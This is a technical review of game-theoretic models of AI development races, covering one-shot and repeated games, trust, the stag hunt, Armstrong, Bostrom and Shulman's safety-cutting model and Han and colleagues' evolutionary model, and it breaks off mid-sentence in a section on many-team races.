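# Game-theoretic models of AI development races and the role of repeated interaction

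## Safety as a cooperation problem, played once or many times

In an AI development race, several companies or states try to build the same kind of advanced AI system, and the first to succeed gets the largest reward. The main worry about such races is safety. Testing a system and fixing the problems found takes time and money, and a developer that fears coming second has a reason to spend both on speed instead. Game theory, the branch of mathematics that deals with choices whose results depend on what others choose, gives researchers a way to work out when developers would put speed ahead of safety and what might weaken their reason to do so.

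Whether AI developers cooperate on safety depends a good deal on whether they will interact again. In a one-shot game, such as Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman's well-known model of an AI race, each player chooses once and nobody can respond afterwards. In a repeated game, the same players choose many times and can base each choice on what the others did before, so a company that cuts its safety work has to consider how its rivals will respond.

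### What safety costs in a race

*The Role of Cooperation in Responsible AI Development* (Askell, Brundage and Hadfield, 2019) begins with what a careful company gives up. It spends money on data, testing and research into social effects. It may also accept worse performance, such as by limiting a self-driving car's speed, or lose revenue by deciding not to build a product, such as a facial recognition system. And it may reach the market late, which is a serious disadvantage if the first company there can lock in customers or secure scarce chips and talent.

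Latecomers can copy the leader's research and learn from its mistakes, and the three authors, all then at OpenAI, concede that these advantages sometimes outweigh the benefits of being first. Their argument is about the more pessimistic cases, where coming first is worth at least a moderate amount.

In those cases, companies can all end up cutting safety spending. If one company moves money from safety to speed, its expected place in the race improves and everyone else's gets worse, so the others have a reason to make the same cut. Once they all have, their relative positions are roughly the same as before, but their systems are riskier. Drug companies also gain from reaching the market early, yet they do not race to the bottom on safety. Askell and colleagues think the most plausible explanation is that regulation, liability and customers penalize their failures. They expect these pressures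 to be weaker for AI, where neither buyers nor regulators can easily tell how safe a system is.

### Two companies and one choice

Askell and colleagues reduce the race to two companies to see what would make a company give up speed for safety. Each company can cooperate, by keeping up an acceptable level of safety work, or defect, by letting it drop in order to go faster. Companies that cooperate in this sense still compete on everything else. The table gives the payoff to the company that chooses the row.

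| | Rival cooperates | Rival defects |
|---|---|---|
| **Company cooperates** | a | b |
| **Company defects** | c | d |

Let p be the probability that the company assigns to its rival cooperating, which is what the authors mean by trust. Cooperating is the better choice when

pa + (1 − p)b > pc + (1 − p)d.

Moving everything to the left makes the inequality easier to read:

p(a − c) + (1 − p)(b − d) > 0.

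The term a − c is what a company gains by cooperating with a cooperator, and b − d is what it gains by cooperating with a defector. Four of the paper's five factors are the four payoffs. Cooperation becomes more attractive when a rises (Shared Upside), when b rises (Low Exposure, meaning that being the only careful company hurts less), when c falls (Low Advantage) and when d falls (Shared Downside). The fifth factor is p itself (High Trust). A footnote in the paper reverses the directions for b and c, but the directions given here follow from the inequality.

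Fines for unsafe products lower c and d, and customers who pay extra for safe ones raise a and b. A close race raises c, because a small cut in safety may then be enough to take the lead.

Trust alone cannot produce cooperation in a prisoner's dilemma, the game in which c > a > d > b. Defecting gives a company a higher payoff whatever its rival does, yet both companies do worse if both defect than if both cooperate. Because a − c and b − d are both negative, any weighted average of them is also negative, so defecting is better however much a company trusts its rival to cooperate. Mutual defection is the only Nash equilibrium, the only pair of choices from which neither company gains by changing its own choice alone.

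Trusting a rival more can strengthen a company's incentive to defect. In the payoffs that Axelrod (1984) uses throughout *The Evolution of Cooperation*, each player gets 3 if both cooperate and 1 if both defect. If only one defects, it gets 5 and the other gets 0. A company that thinks its rival will cooperate with probability p therefore expects to gain 1 + p by defecting instead of cooperating, and this gain rises with p. Askell and colleagues warn that trust can reduce the incentive to cooperate in what they call anti-coordination games, where each player wants to do the opposite of the other, but this example shows that it can also happen in an ordinary prisoner's dilemma.

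Trust comes into its own in the stag hunt, a game in which cooperating is best if the other cooperates and defecting is best if the other defects (a > c and d > b, with a > d). Mutual cooperation and mutual defection are both equilibria there, and a company should cooperate once p exceeds

(d − b) / [(a − c) + (d − b)].

### What repetition adds

Axelrod, a political scientist, argued that selfish players can come to cooperate without being forced because they might meet again. The weight of the next round relative to the present one, w, measures what he calls the shadow of the future. It combines the chance of a next round with the discount that players put on later gains.

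Suppose the rival plays grim trigger, a rule that cooperates until the first defection and then defects for ever. A company that always cooperates earns a in every round, which adds up to a/(1 − w). A company that defects earns c once and d ever after, a total of c + wd/(1 − w). Multiply both totals by 1 − w, and cooperation is at least as good when

w ≥ (c − a)/(c − d).

With Axelrod's payoffs the threshold is (5 − 3)/(5 − 1), or 1/2.

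Grim trigger is a harsh rule, and one misunderstanding would end cooperation for good. The conditional strategy, better known as tit for tat, starts by cooperating and then copies the rival's last move. This rule won both of the computer tournaments that Axelrod ran. Because it forgives, it is open to a second kind of abuse, in which a company defects, cooperates for one round while it takes its punishment, and then defects again. The income from this runs c, b, c, b and so on, for a total of (c + wb)/(1 − w²). To make that unprofitable as well, Axelrod needs a further condition:

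w ≥ (c − a)/(a − b).

With his payoffs this comes to 2/3. He proved that if neither constant defection nor alternation beats tit for tat, no other strategy does, so tit for tat sustains cooperation only if w is at least the larger of the two thresholds. At w = 0.6, for example, steady cooperation against tit for tat earns 7.5 points and constant defection earns 6.5, but alternation earns 7.8. Grim trigger would sustain cooperation at that weight, but tit for tat would not.

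Askell and colleagues write that their factors also help when the game has many moves. That is mostly true, with one exception.

| Factor | Grim-trigger threshold, (c − a)/(c − d) | Further threshold for tit for tat, (c − a)/(a − b) |
|---|---|---|
| Shared Upside (higher a) | lowers it | lowers it |
| Low Advantage (lower c) | lowers it | lowers it |
| Shared Downside (lower d) | lowers it | no effect |
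| Low Exposure (higher b) | no effect | raises it |
| High Trust (higher p) | does not appear | does not appear |

Low Exposure has the opposite of its intended effect because b is the loss that an alternating company takes in its rounds of punishment. Reducing the loss from being the only careful developer therefore also reduces the penalty for defecting, apologising and defecting again.

Trust does not appear in either formula because both assume that the rival is playing grim trigger or tit for tat. In practice a company still has to judge which kind of rival it faces, because Axelrod also proved that constant defection is always stable: if the rival will never cooperate, there is no point in starting. He therefore slightly overstates the case when he writes, in a short chapter adapted from the book, that cooperation rests on "not really trust, but the durability of the relationship".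 His payoffs can be used to calculate how sure the company needs to be. At w = 0.9, two tit-for-tat players earn 30 points each and two constant defectors earn 10 each. When the two types meet, the defector gets 14 and the tit-for-tat player 9. With those totals in place of a, b, c and d in the table, the game is a stag hunt, much as Askell and colleagues suggest in a footnote. Tit for tat is the better choice if the company thinks its rival has a chance above 1/17, about 6%, of playing the same way, whereas in a single round defection would be better however much the company trusted its rival.

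Because of results like this, the authors think one-shot analysis tends to be too pessimistic. They point out that a real race to the bottom would unfold over many interactions, and companies would have both the opportunity and the motive to cooperate early in order to build trust and avoid retaliation. They also doubt that the race must have a finishing line. It might be a perpetual contest to stay ahead, which would fit the repeated game better.

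This case for cooperation depends on w, however, and on neither company knowing which round is the last. If both know when the game ends, neither has a reason to cooperate in the final round, so neither has a reason to cooperate in the round before, and so on back to the first. Askell and colleagues warn in another footnote that if AI progress is very rapid, responsible development may be more like a one-shot game, which reduces the incentive to cooperate. Few rounds would then remain in which to punish a company for defecting. Axelrod describes a similar effect in failing businesses. Customers stop paying a manufacturer that looks close to bankruptcy because they no longer expect to need it. A leading laboratory might likewise stop cooperating with a fading rival.

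Companies and governments can raise w by interacting more often, because w is the weight of the next move relative to the current one, and a shorter wait makes the next move count for more. Suppose, for illustration, that next year counts for 0.4 as much as this one. If developers could check each other's safety work only once a year, cooperation would fail at Axelrod's payoffs. With quarterly checks, the same impatience gives a weight of about 0.8 per round, which is above both thresholds. This assumes that a company notices a defection before the next move, and slow detection would undo much of the gain.

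Askell and colleagues recommend four strategies. The one that best fits this reasoning is for companies to open more of their development to outside scrutiny, preferably in small reciprocal steps, so that a company would gain little by cheating at any one step. The others are to correct mistaken beliefs about how far the companies' interests conflict, to do joint research on shared problems, and to reward high safety standards with anything from public praise to early access to computing power.

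### A prize that ends the game

Axelrod's results assume that neither player can eliminate the other or leave the game, so a defector always has to face its victim again. This assumption may fit AI less well than it fits trade barriers and trench warfare. Axelrod mentions in a note that the game's ending might depend on how play has gone, but he leaves that possibility for others to examine. It could matter a great deal in an AI race, because the winner might gain a lead that no rival can ever challenge.

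An example with invented numbers for the prize shows the effect. With Axelrod's payoffs, w at 0.9 and a rival that plays grim trigger, cooperation is worth 30 and defection 14. Suppose the first defection also brings a 20% chance of winning a prize of 100, and winning ends the game. The defector gets 5 in the first round and an expected 20 from the prize. In the 80% of cases where it does not win, mutual defection follows and is worth 9, which adds 7.2. Defection is now worth 32.2, more than the 30 from cooperation, so cooperation fails.

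Repetition can still sustain cooperation here, but only if the players place much more weight on future rounds. The minimum weight rises from 1/2 to 10/11 (about 0.91), and to about 0.99 with a prize of 1,000. The prize both adds to the reward for defecting and removes the later rounds in which the rival would have punished the winner.

The example makes cooperation look harder in one respect, because it gives careful companies no chance at the prize. In a real race one of them might well win it, so the temptation to defect would come only from the extra chance gained by rushing. On the other hand, the example understates the temptation by giving a defector only one attempt at the prize, when a real one could keep trying.

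### Whether the race is a prisoner's dilemma at all

The discussion so far has started from the prisoner's dilemma. *The AI Race is Not a Prisoner's Dilemma*, a 2026 essay on the forum LessWrong, disputes that starting point for the race to superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than people. It argues that players who take the danger seriously are in a stag hunt, even if they play only once.

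The model behind the argument is short. Two sides each decide whether to build or to pause, and if both pause, nothing happens and both get 0. Winning with an AI that stays under control is worth V, and losing to such an AI costs the same amount. With probability r the winner loses control of its AI, and then everyone loses D. If both build, each has an even chance of winning. A side that builds alone can therefore expect (1 − r)V − rD. That beats the 0 from a joint pause only if

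r < V/(V + D).

The game is a prisoner's dilemma below this value of r and a stag hunt above it. The crossover is at 10% if catastrophe is nine times as bad as winning is good, and at 1% if it is 99 times as bad. Several heads of leading laboratories have publicly put the risk at 10% or more, or declined to call it negligible, and the essay concludes that an agreement is feasible given their stated views.

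Others have reached similar conclusions through different arguments. Katzke and Futerman (2025) call the contest between states a "trust dilemma", another name for a stag hunt, because the assumptions that make superintelligence worth racing for also make the race extremely dangerous. Grace (2026), in *AI as a Trojan horse race*, makes the weaker claim that going fast is not clearly good even for a selfish player.

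*A Prisoner’s Dilemma in the Race to Artificial General Intelligence* (Abraham, Kavner and Moon, 2025), a report from the policy research organisation RAND, formally models the opposite case. Two countries each choose between a baseline pace and an accelerated one. When the advantage of being first exceeds the perceived risks of haste, both tend to accelerate. When the risks are greater, they may still accelerate, but cooperation becomes more stable. The outcome in the LessWrong essay depends on much the same comparison, but the players have different choices. In the RAND model, exactly one country is certain to develop artificial general intelligence, AI that can stand in for people at most or all cognitive work of economic or military use, so restraint only means going more slowly. In the essay, both sides can stop, and doing so prevents catastrophe. If a joint halt is unrealistic, the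 RAND model is the better description.

A less formal objection is that a side that discovers it has lost cannot retaliate. The essay quotes Leopold Aschenbrenner, who wrote in 2024 that "breakout" from any agreement would be too easy, and the commentator Hunter Ash, who argues that building such an AI and firing it are the same act. Ash concludes that deterrence fails unless the probability of doom is well above 50%. In the essay's model, that figure is right only if catastrophe is no worse than winning is good, which few people would accept. A commentary from the Lowy Institute, an Australian think tank, argues that states will race even when catastrophe is likely, because certain defeat looks worse. That may be a good prediction, but it does not show that the game is a prisoner's dilemma, because in a stag hunt too, a player that expects its rival to build does better by building.

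The payoffs also depend on whose interests the table represents. According to an article in TIME, it may matter little to most people whether Meta beats Microsoft, but researchers and investors seeking fame and fortune might care much more. A reader of the LessWrong essay commented that, for an individual leader, superintelligence could make the difference between dying of old age and living more or less forever. Both considerations raise V for the people who decide, so they would accept more risk before preferring to pause.

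The essay grants that the hard part of a stag hunt is assurance, and the model gives a rough estimate of how much the players need. Under its assumptions, a side should pause only if it believes the other will pause with probability above (1 − r)V/(rD). If catastrophe is again nine times as bad as winning is good, a side must be certain that its rival will pause when the risk is 10%, but needs only about 81% confidence at 12% and about 44% at 20%. An agreement is therefore very fragile just above the crossover, where a little doubt about the other side's compliance is enough to restart the race. These thresholds may be too high, because r in this model is the same whether one side builds or both do. If racing itself makes loss of control more likely, mutual racing is worse than the model assumes, and each side needs less assurance to prefer pausing.

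Fear of catastrophe and fear of retaliation both reduce what a player can expect from defecting alone, and either can turn a prisoner's dilemma into a stag hunt. A prize that ends the game removes the threat of retaliation, because the loser gets no further move, but the winner could still lose control of its own system.

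## A race run once: the model of Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) works out how far developers would cut safety in a one-shot race where winning the prize ends the game. The Future of Humanity Institute at Oxford University released it as a report, and the journal *AI & Society* published it in 2016. Several later models of AI races build on it.

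In the model, n teams compete to build the first very powerful AI. Each team has a capability x, drawn uniformly at random between 0 and µ, and chooses a safety level s, from 0 (no precautions) to 1 (total safety). Its score is x − s, and the team with the highest score wins. The winner's AI works with probability s and causes a disaster with probability 1 − s.

A team gets 1 if its own AI succeeds, 1 − e if a rival's AI succeeds, and 0 if there is a disaster, whoever caused it. The enmity e ranges from 0, where the team does not mind who succeeds, to 1, where it finds a rival's success as bad as a disaster.

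Full safety lowers a team's score by one point, so µ measures how much ability matters compared with skipping precautions. At µ = 1.5, dropping every precaution closes two-thirds of the gap between the weakest and the strongest possible team. At µ = 10, it closes only a tenth. *Safe Transformative AI via a Windfall Clause* (2021), which reuses the model, interprets µ as the average difficulty of building transformative AI relative to the difficulty of making it fully safe.

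### How much safety each team chooses

The three authors look for the Nash equilibrium, and they find that it depends on what the teams know about capabilities.

Suppose that nobody knows any team's capability, including their own. All teams then choose the same s, and each wins with probability 1/n. If one team lowers its safety by a tiny amount ε, its chance of winning rises by ε/µ. Winning is worth s to it and losing is worth (1 − e)s, so the extra chance brings a gain of εes/µ. But the team might have won anyway, with probability 1/n, and in that case its AI is now less likely to work. That costs it ε/n. The gain and the cost balance when

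s = µ/(en).

If this comes to more than 1, every team chooses total safety. The same cap applies in the other two cases.

Now suppose that each team knows its own capability but not its rivals'. A team with capability x wins if all the others are weaker, which has probability (x/µ)ⁿ⁻¹. Weighing a small cut in the same way leads to the condition es(n − 1) = x(1 − s′), where s′ is the rate at which safety rises with capability. The solution is

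s = x/(en − e + 1).

Strong teams therefore spend some of their advantage on safety, while weak teams cut it.

If everyone knows everything, only the top two teams matter. Call the leader's advantage in capability Δ. To overtake a leader with safety s, the runner-up has to push its own safety just below s − Δ, so winning would be worth about s − Δ to it. Letting the leader win is worth (1 − e)s. The runner-up has no reason to overtake as long as es ≤ Δ, so the leader can afford

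s = Δ/e.

Two teams of exactly equal ability end up taking no precautions at any level of enmity e above zero, because each can beat the other by being slightly less careful. Disaster is then certain and both get a payoff of 0. If both had taken full precautions, each would have had an expected payoff of 1 − e/2.

Armstrong and colleagues calculate the overall probability of disaster by averaging the winner's risk, 1 − s, over all the capabilities the teams could randomly be assigned. In the table, K stands for en − e + 1.

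| What teams know | Probability of disaster when µ is low | Probability of disaster when µ is high |
|---|---|---|
| No capabilities | 1 − µ/(en), if µ < en | 0 |
| Their own | 1 − nµ/[(n + 1)K], if µ < K | Kⁿ/[(n + 1)µⁿ] |
| Everyone's | 1 − µ/[e(n + 1)], if µ < e | 1 − µ/[e(n + 1)] + (µ − e)ⁿ⁺¹/[e(n + 1)µⁿ] |

Some worked values make the pattern easier to see.

| µ | Teams | Enmity | No capabilities known | Own capability known | All capabilities known |
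|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5 | 2 | 1 | 25% | 50% | 52% |
| 1.5 | 5 | 1 | 70% | 75% | 75% |
| 1.5 | 2 | 0.5 | 0% | 33% | 30% |
| 1.5 | 5 | 0.5 | 40% | 58% | 54% |
| 5 | 2 | 0.5 | 0% | 3% | 10% |
| 5 | 5 | 0.5 | 0% | 1% | 22% |

Lower enmity and a higher µ both reduce the risk. Armstrong and colleagues think µ depends mostly on the technology, so little can be done about it except to steer research towards approaches in which recklessness gains little. Enmity seems easier to influence, through shared discoveries, joint projects or agreement on common aims.

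### Why knowledge raises the risk

Surprisingly, the race is safest when teams know nothing about capabilities, including their own. With two teams, e = 1 and µ = 1.5, such teams choose a safety level of 0.75. Once teams know their own capabilities, only the strongest possible team chooses 0.75, and a team of average ability chooses half that. A weak team that knows it is weak expects to lose, so it gives up little by cutting safety. Strong teams also use part of their advantage to be careful, which brings the scores closer together. A small cut in safety then lets a team overtake more rivals than it otherwise would.

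When all capabilities are public, the danger comes from close races, because a leader with a small lead cuts precautions to stay ahead. Whether this is worse than private knowledge depends on enmity and on µ. With two teams and e = 0.5, a lead of 0.5 is enough for total safety, and at µ = 1.5 the leader has such a lead in about 44% of cases. If each team knew only its own capability, only the strongest possible team would take full precautions. Public knowledge is therefore slightly safer in this case, with a 30% risk of disaster compared with 33%.

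At high µ the order reverses, and private knowledge is safer than public knowledge. With private knowledge, the outcome is risky only if the winner is weak, which requires every team to be weak, and the probability of that falls in proportion to 1/µⁿ. With public knowledge, the outcome is risky whenever the top two teams are close in capability, and the probability of that falls only in proportion to 1/µ.

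This also explains the one situation in which more teams lower the risk, which is when each team knows only its own capability and µ is high. A larger field then makes it less likely that every team is weak. At µ = 5 and e = 0.5, going from two teams to five lowers the risk from 3% to about 1%. More teams usually raise the risk. When nobody knows any capabilities, for example, each team in a crowded field is less likely to be the winner whose AI fails, so it loses less by cutting safety. When capabilities are public, the closest rival is likely to be closer in a larger field, and at the same µ and e, going from two teams to five raises the risk from 10% to 22%.

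This result gives only limited support to an argument against openness between rivals. In the example with two teams and e = 1, nearly all of the increase, from 25% to 50%, comes from teams learning about themselves. Learning about each other adds only two points. No policy could realistically stop a laboratory from finding out how good it is, so the practical comparison is between private and public knowledge, and which is safer in the model depends on the parameter values.

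Armstrong and colleagues thought in 2013 that AI research was close to the case of complete ignorance, because organisations knew their resources but not how hard the problem was. That view is harder to defend now that companies sell their systems and anyone can compare them. Fudenberg and Koh (2026), in *Cooperating against Catastrophe*, distinguish between firms' deployed capabilities, which are public, and their internal ones, which are often private. On that description, the present race lies between the private and public cases.

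### One choice and no reply

Armstrong and colleagues suggest that real teams might reach the equilibrium by a ratchet, with each repeatedly reducing its safety a little in response to the others. If teams could observe these cuts, they could also observe each other restoring safety. But the model includes only the end of this process, and Fudenberg and Koh accordingly class it as a static game of "once-and-for-all decisions". In their own model, where firms can respond to each other, hidden progress makes mutual restraint harder to sustain, because a firm can build a larger lead before its rival reacts. Armstrong and colleagues hint at the same problem in a footnote to the 2013 report, warning that secrecy can get in the way of the trust that agreements need.

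The assumption of equal enmity matters less for the general picture, but relaxing it shows whose enmity affects the leader's safety. In the public case, the argument about overtaking involves only the runner-up's enmity. If the leader is ahead by 0.4, its safety is 0.4 when the runner-up's enmity is 1 and 0.8 when that enmity is 0.5. Under these assumptions, reassuring the runner-up would do more for safety than reassuring the leader.

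The model also assumes that disaster is equally bad for everyone. Emery-Xu, Park and Trager (2023), in *Uncertainty, Information, and Risk in International Technology Races*, relax this assumption in an extension of the model to races between states. They suppose that autocracies mind disaster less than democracies do. An autocracy then takes more risk, and a democracy racing against it also takes more risk than it would against another democracy.

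### Adding luck, and the loser's mistakes

The main change that Emery-Xu and colleagues make is to let the weaker side win sometimes. In the original model the higher score always wins, even if the difference is tiny. In theirs, two states with scores k₁ and k₂ compete, and the first wins with probability

e^(mk₁) / [e^(mk₁) + e^(mk₂)],

where e is now the mathematical constant 2.718… rather than enmity. The number m measures how decisive a lead is. At m = 0 the race is a coin toss, and as m grows without limit the original model returns. At m = 6, a lead of 0.1 gives a 65% chance of winning and a lead of 0.5 gives 95%.

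More decisive races are usually more dangerous, because a given cut in safety improves a team's odds by more. Luck also affects whether public or private knowledge is more dangerous. When the higher score always wins, either of two closely matched rivals can secure the win with a tiny cut in safety, which is why public knowledge is so damaging for them. If the same cut only shifts the odds slightly, it soon stops being worth the risk. Luck has less of a restraining effect on the weak teams that cause most of the danger under private knowledge. With µ = 1.44 and an enmity of 0.9, Emery-Xu and colleagues find that public knowledge is more dangerous than private knowledge when m is above about 6 and safer below that.

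Those values may favour openness somewhat. In the original formulas, which exclude luck, they give a risk of about 49.5% whether knowledge is private or public, so a modest amount of luck could determine which is safer. The broader result still undermines any general rule that rivals should keep their capabilities secret. It also suggests that publicity does most harm late in a race, when everyone can see what remains to be done.

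Emery-Xu and colleagues illustrate this with the atomic bomb. In 1939 and 1940, estimates of the uranium-235 needed ranged from one pound to 44 tons, and scientists were still publishing important results on fission. By 1942 the American and British governments were much more confident that a bomb was feasible. The United States then greatly increased its spending, and later went ahead with the first test although the physicist Edward Teller and some colleagues still worried that it might ignite the atmosphere. The timing fits the model, but the United States had also entered the war in December 1941, which would have increased the urgency anyway.

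Their example of harmful secrecy is the missile race of the 1950s. Soviet leaders exaggerated their arsenal, the US Air Force believed it was far behind, and the United States built missiles quickly. In 1961 the Americans, who had 40 missiles, discovered that the Soviet Union had 4. This supports the idea that honest disclosure can calm a race, but it matches the model only loosely, because states in the model do not know their rival's capability but are not deceived about it.

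The article also drops the assumption that only the winner's safety counts, since a losing developer may run dangerous tests before the race is over. Emery-Xu and colleagues let overall safety be a weighted average of the two sides' levels, with the winner's weight ranging from 1 down to one half. As that weight falls, each side bears less of the consequences of its own carelessness and takes fewer precautions. When neither of two teams knows its own or the other's capability, e = 1, µ = 1.5 and luck plays no part, their formula gives a disaster risk of 62.5% if both sides count equally, compared with 25% if only the winner counts. The original model may therefore be too optimistic about races in which every leading developer runs hazardous experiments.

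### More firms, and a prize not worth winning

In Armstrong and colleagues' model, somebody always builds the AI and disaster has the lowest payoff, 0, so no team can regret having entered. *The AGI Race and Existential Risk* (Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn, 2026) models a race in which winning can leave a firm worse off. Firms divide limited resources between speed and safety. Speed raises a firm's chance of reaching artificial general intelligence (AGI) first, while safety lowers the risk of doom but delays AGI.

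If more firms split the same total resources, they put a larger share into speed, so AGI arrives sooner and is more likely to end in catastrophe. Gan (2026), in *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI*, likewise finds that each laboratory races harder as the number of laboratories grows, provided that the hazard from the industry as a whole does not depend on their number. If every new laboratory adds its own hazard, each laboratory may put less into research, but total risk still rises in the cases Gan calculates.

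Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues also identify a critical number of firms above which the expected value of achieving AGI turns from positive to negative for a firm, yet the firms keep racing. In an article from UChicago Harris (2026), the public policy school where two of the three authors work, Dziuda explains that they do so because a catastrophe would hit a firm whether or not it had taken part, so it may as well try to win.

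Some invented numbers show how this can be rational. Suppose that success is worth 100 to the winner, catastrophe is worth −400 to every firm, and the chance of catastrophe is 30%. Achieving AGI is then worth 70 − 120, or −50, to the winner. A firm that stays out while others build expects −120, because it shares the risk of catastrophe and cannot win. If it joins and has a one-in-five chance of winning, it expects 14 − 120, or −106. So it joins, although it would prefer that nobody built AGI. The argument depends on the firm's own entry adding little to the danger. If joining raised the chance of catastrophe above one third, the firm would do better to stay out.

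In the model, giving each firm more resources always brings AGI forward, but the effect on risk depends on the critical number. When there are few firms, extra resources can lower the risk of catastrophe because firms spend some of them on safety, whereas in a crowded market they raise it. Limits on computing power could therefore raise the risk if regulators imposed them on a small number of firms. Dziuda favours having fewer competitors and giving more support to those that remain. The paper also finds that a cautious public project can help in some circumstances, both as a safer route to AGI and because private firms respond by taking more care.

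A firm can produce a similar response by credibly committing to a slower and safer approach, and all the firms may end up better off. Gan's results suggest that the benefit could be modest, since rivals slow down only partly when a single laboratory restrains itself, and risk falls much less than under a rule that binds everyone. The commitment also has to be hard to reverse, because once its rivals had slowed down, the firm would gain by speeding up again, and in a race run once they would have no chance to respond.

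## A race of many rounds: short and long timelines in the evolutionary models

In the best-known model of a race with many rounds, whether the chance to respond to rivals makes companies more careful depends on how large the prize is compared with what they earn during the race. *To regulate or not* (Han, Pereira and colleagues, preprint 2019, journal version 2020) sets out the model. It tracks which habits spread when companies copy whoever is doing well, whereas the teams in Armstrong and colleagues' model work out a best response.

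### Income along the way

Two companies race towards a goal that takes W rounds of safe development. In each round, each company works either safely or unsafely. Unsafe work is s times as fast, so a company that always works unsafely needs only W/s rounds, and it also avoids the safety cost c. The companies share a market worth b per round in proportion to their speed. The company that finishes first takes the prize B, and companies that tie split it.

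Unsafe work carries two risks for a company. The first is a setback that wipes out everything it has gained. The probability of this is proportional to the share of rounds in which the company was unsafe, and reaches p_r if it was unsafe in all of them. The second is that others discover the unsafe work, which happens with probability p_fo in each unsafe round. The company then earns nothing in that round, and a safe rival takes the whole market.

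Han and colleagues mostly use b = 4, c = 1, s = 1.5 and B = 10,000. With no detection, the company that chooses the row earns the following income per round.

| | Rival safe | Rival unsafe |
|---|---|---|
| **Safe** | 1 | 0.6 |
| **Unsafe** | 2.4 | 2 |

Two unsafe companies earn more than two safe ones, so these payoffs do not form a prisoner's dilemma. Copying a rival's unsafe move therefore punishes the rival only mildly, cutting its income from 2.4 to 2. Only the setback risk or detection can give the pair a reason to prefer safety.

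Each company follows one of three strategies: always safe, always unsafe, or the conditional strategy (Axelrod's tit for tat). In a population of 100 companies, one company now and then compares its average payoff per round with another's and switches to the other's strategy with probability

1 / [1 + e^(−β × difference)],

where the difference is the other's payoff minus its own and β measures how strongly success attracts imitators. At β = 0.1, a company that is 10 points per round behind switches with probability 73%. Occasionally a company tries a strategy at random. Han and colleagues then calculate how much of the time the population spends with each strategy. There is a shortcut for any two strategies: the one that tends to take over is the one that earns more when half the population plays each.

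### Why a hundred rounds are too few

In the short race W is 100, so the prize is worth 100 per round and income hardly matters. Leave income out for the moment. Two safe companies each expect half the prize after W rounds, or B/(2W) per round. Two unsafe companies finish sooner and each get sB/(2W) per round, provided that no setback strikes. Both do better with safety if B/(2W) > (1 − p_r)sB/(2W), which simplifies to

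p_r > 1 − 1/s.

Whether safety spreads is a different matter. In an evenly split population, a safe company gets B/(2W) against its own kind and nothing against an unsafe one, which always beats it to the prize. An unsafe company gets (1 − p_r)sB/W against a safe one and half of that against its own kind. Adding up each side, safety takes over only if 1 > 3s(1 − p_r), or

p_r > 1 − 1/(3s).

At s = 1.5, the thresholds of 0.33 and 0.78 divide the possible risks into three zones. Above 0.78, companies become safe without regulation. Below 0.33, they become unsafe, and on average they earn more that way. Han and colleagues call the range between the thresholds the dilemma zone, where companies would all do better with safety but unsafe work spreads anyway. The researchers argue that unsafe work calls for regulation only in this zone.

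The lower threshold depends on counting payoffs per round, which treats a company that finishes early as if it could immediately enter another race for an equal prize. If the companies race only once and care about their total earnings, joint haste brings the prize sooner but doesn't make it larger. The same comparison then puts the lower threshold below 1% and the upper one at about two-thirds, so the zone in which haste benefits everyone almost disappears.

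The conditional strategy barely changes the result of a 100-round race, even though it has many chances to retaliate. It plays safe in the first round, which leaves it half a step behind. From then on it copies its unsafe rival and moves just as fast, but it never catches up, so the rival takes the whole prize. If there is no setback, an always-unsafe company earns an average of 152.4 per round against a rival that never retaliates and 152.0 against one that retaliates from the second round on. Retaliation can reduce only the market income, which is worth 4 per round to both companies together, while the prize is worth 100. Detection has little effect for the same reason, since an offender who is caught loses only income.

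### When the finish is far away

In a race of a million rounds, the prize is worth only 0.01 per round. Income then matters far more than the prize, and safe and conditional companies take over at moderate levels of risk. In the example that Han and colleagues plot, with a setback risk of 0.6 and a detection chance of 0.1, always-unsafe companies dominate short races but nearly disappear from long ones.

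In that example, safety's advantage in the long race comes mostly from the setback risk rather than the shadow of the future. An always-safe company earns about 1.0 per round against a safe rival and 0.84 against an unsafe one, while an always-unsafe company expects 0.87 and 0.80 respectively. Safety therefore earns more whatever the rival does, even if no one retaliates.

Retaliation matters at lower risks, where the result depends on a detail of the payoff formulas. A conditional company facing an always-unsafe rival is unsafe in every round but the first. Since setback risk grows with the share of unsafe moves, the company should bear almost the full risk, but the payoff that Han and colleagues print for it includes none. The table gives the setback risk above which each statement holds, with a detection chance of 0.1 and income included.

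| | Short race (W = 100) | Long race (W = 1,000,000) |
|---|---|---|
| Companies earn more if all are safe | 0.34 | 0.49 |
| Always safe beats always unsafe | 0.77 | 0.56 |
| Conditional beats always unsafe, as printed | 0.77 | 0.25 |
| Conditional beats always unsafe, if it bears the risk of its own unsafe moves | 0.78 | 0.50 |

In the model as printed, conditional play makes long races safe at any setback risk above 0.25. If conditional companies bear the risk of their own actions, this threshold rises to about 0.50, almost the same as the level at which safety is better for everyone. Repetition then makes only a small difference, lowering the threshold from 0.56 to about 0.50.

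The omission may be deliberate. *Voluntary safety commitments provide an escape from over-regulation in AI development* (Han, Lenaerts and colleagues, 2021) describes the risk of a setback as growing with the number of unsafe steps the winning team takes, and a conditional company never wins against an always-unsafe one. Tying the risk to the winner makes sense if the danger lies in the finished system. It is harder to defend for a race of a million rounds. Nearly all the payoff in such a race is income from products sold along the way, and the 2019 text describes setbacks as happening during the race.

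The detail affects the model's most surprising recommendation, which is that policy should sometimes promote risk-taking. Han and colleagues recommend this for long races in which companies settle on safety although they would all earn more by taking risks, and the abstract of the journal version, *To Regulate or Not* (2020), repeats the point. In the model as printed, such races occur at setback risks between 0.25 and 0.49. If conditional companies bear the risk, these races disappear at a detection chance (p_fo) of 0.1 but still occur at higher chances. When p_fo is 0.5, always-safe companies win out even with no setback risk, because they take the whole market whenever a rival is caught. At setback risks up to 0.33, however, the companies would earn more if they all took risks.

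A larger reservation is that "social welfare" in this model means the companies' average payoff, which excludes harm to customers and bystanders. The recommendation might suit a product whose failures mainly hurt its maker, but it does not support haste where the public would bear much of the damage. Han and colleagues did test a version in which one company's setback also hurts its competitors. The short-race results stayed the same, and companies became more willing to take risks in long races.

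Whether a race counts as long depends on the prize per round compared with income, and with these numbers the two are equal at 2,500 rounds. At a risk of 0.6 and a detection chance of 0.1, the conditional strategy starts to beat constant haste at about 2,900 rounds as printed, or about 19,000 if it bears its own risk. Nobody knows how many "rounds" a real AI race has, so these figures mean little. But the same ratio would also fall in a race of the same length if the prize were smaller or the income from current products larger.

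### More teams, and promises made before the start

Adding competitors makes the dilemma worse. A safe team gets a share of the prize only if everybody else is safe too, and the more teams there are, the likelier it is that one of them is not. For N teams in a short race, the upper threshold becomes

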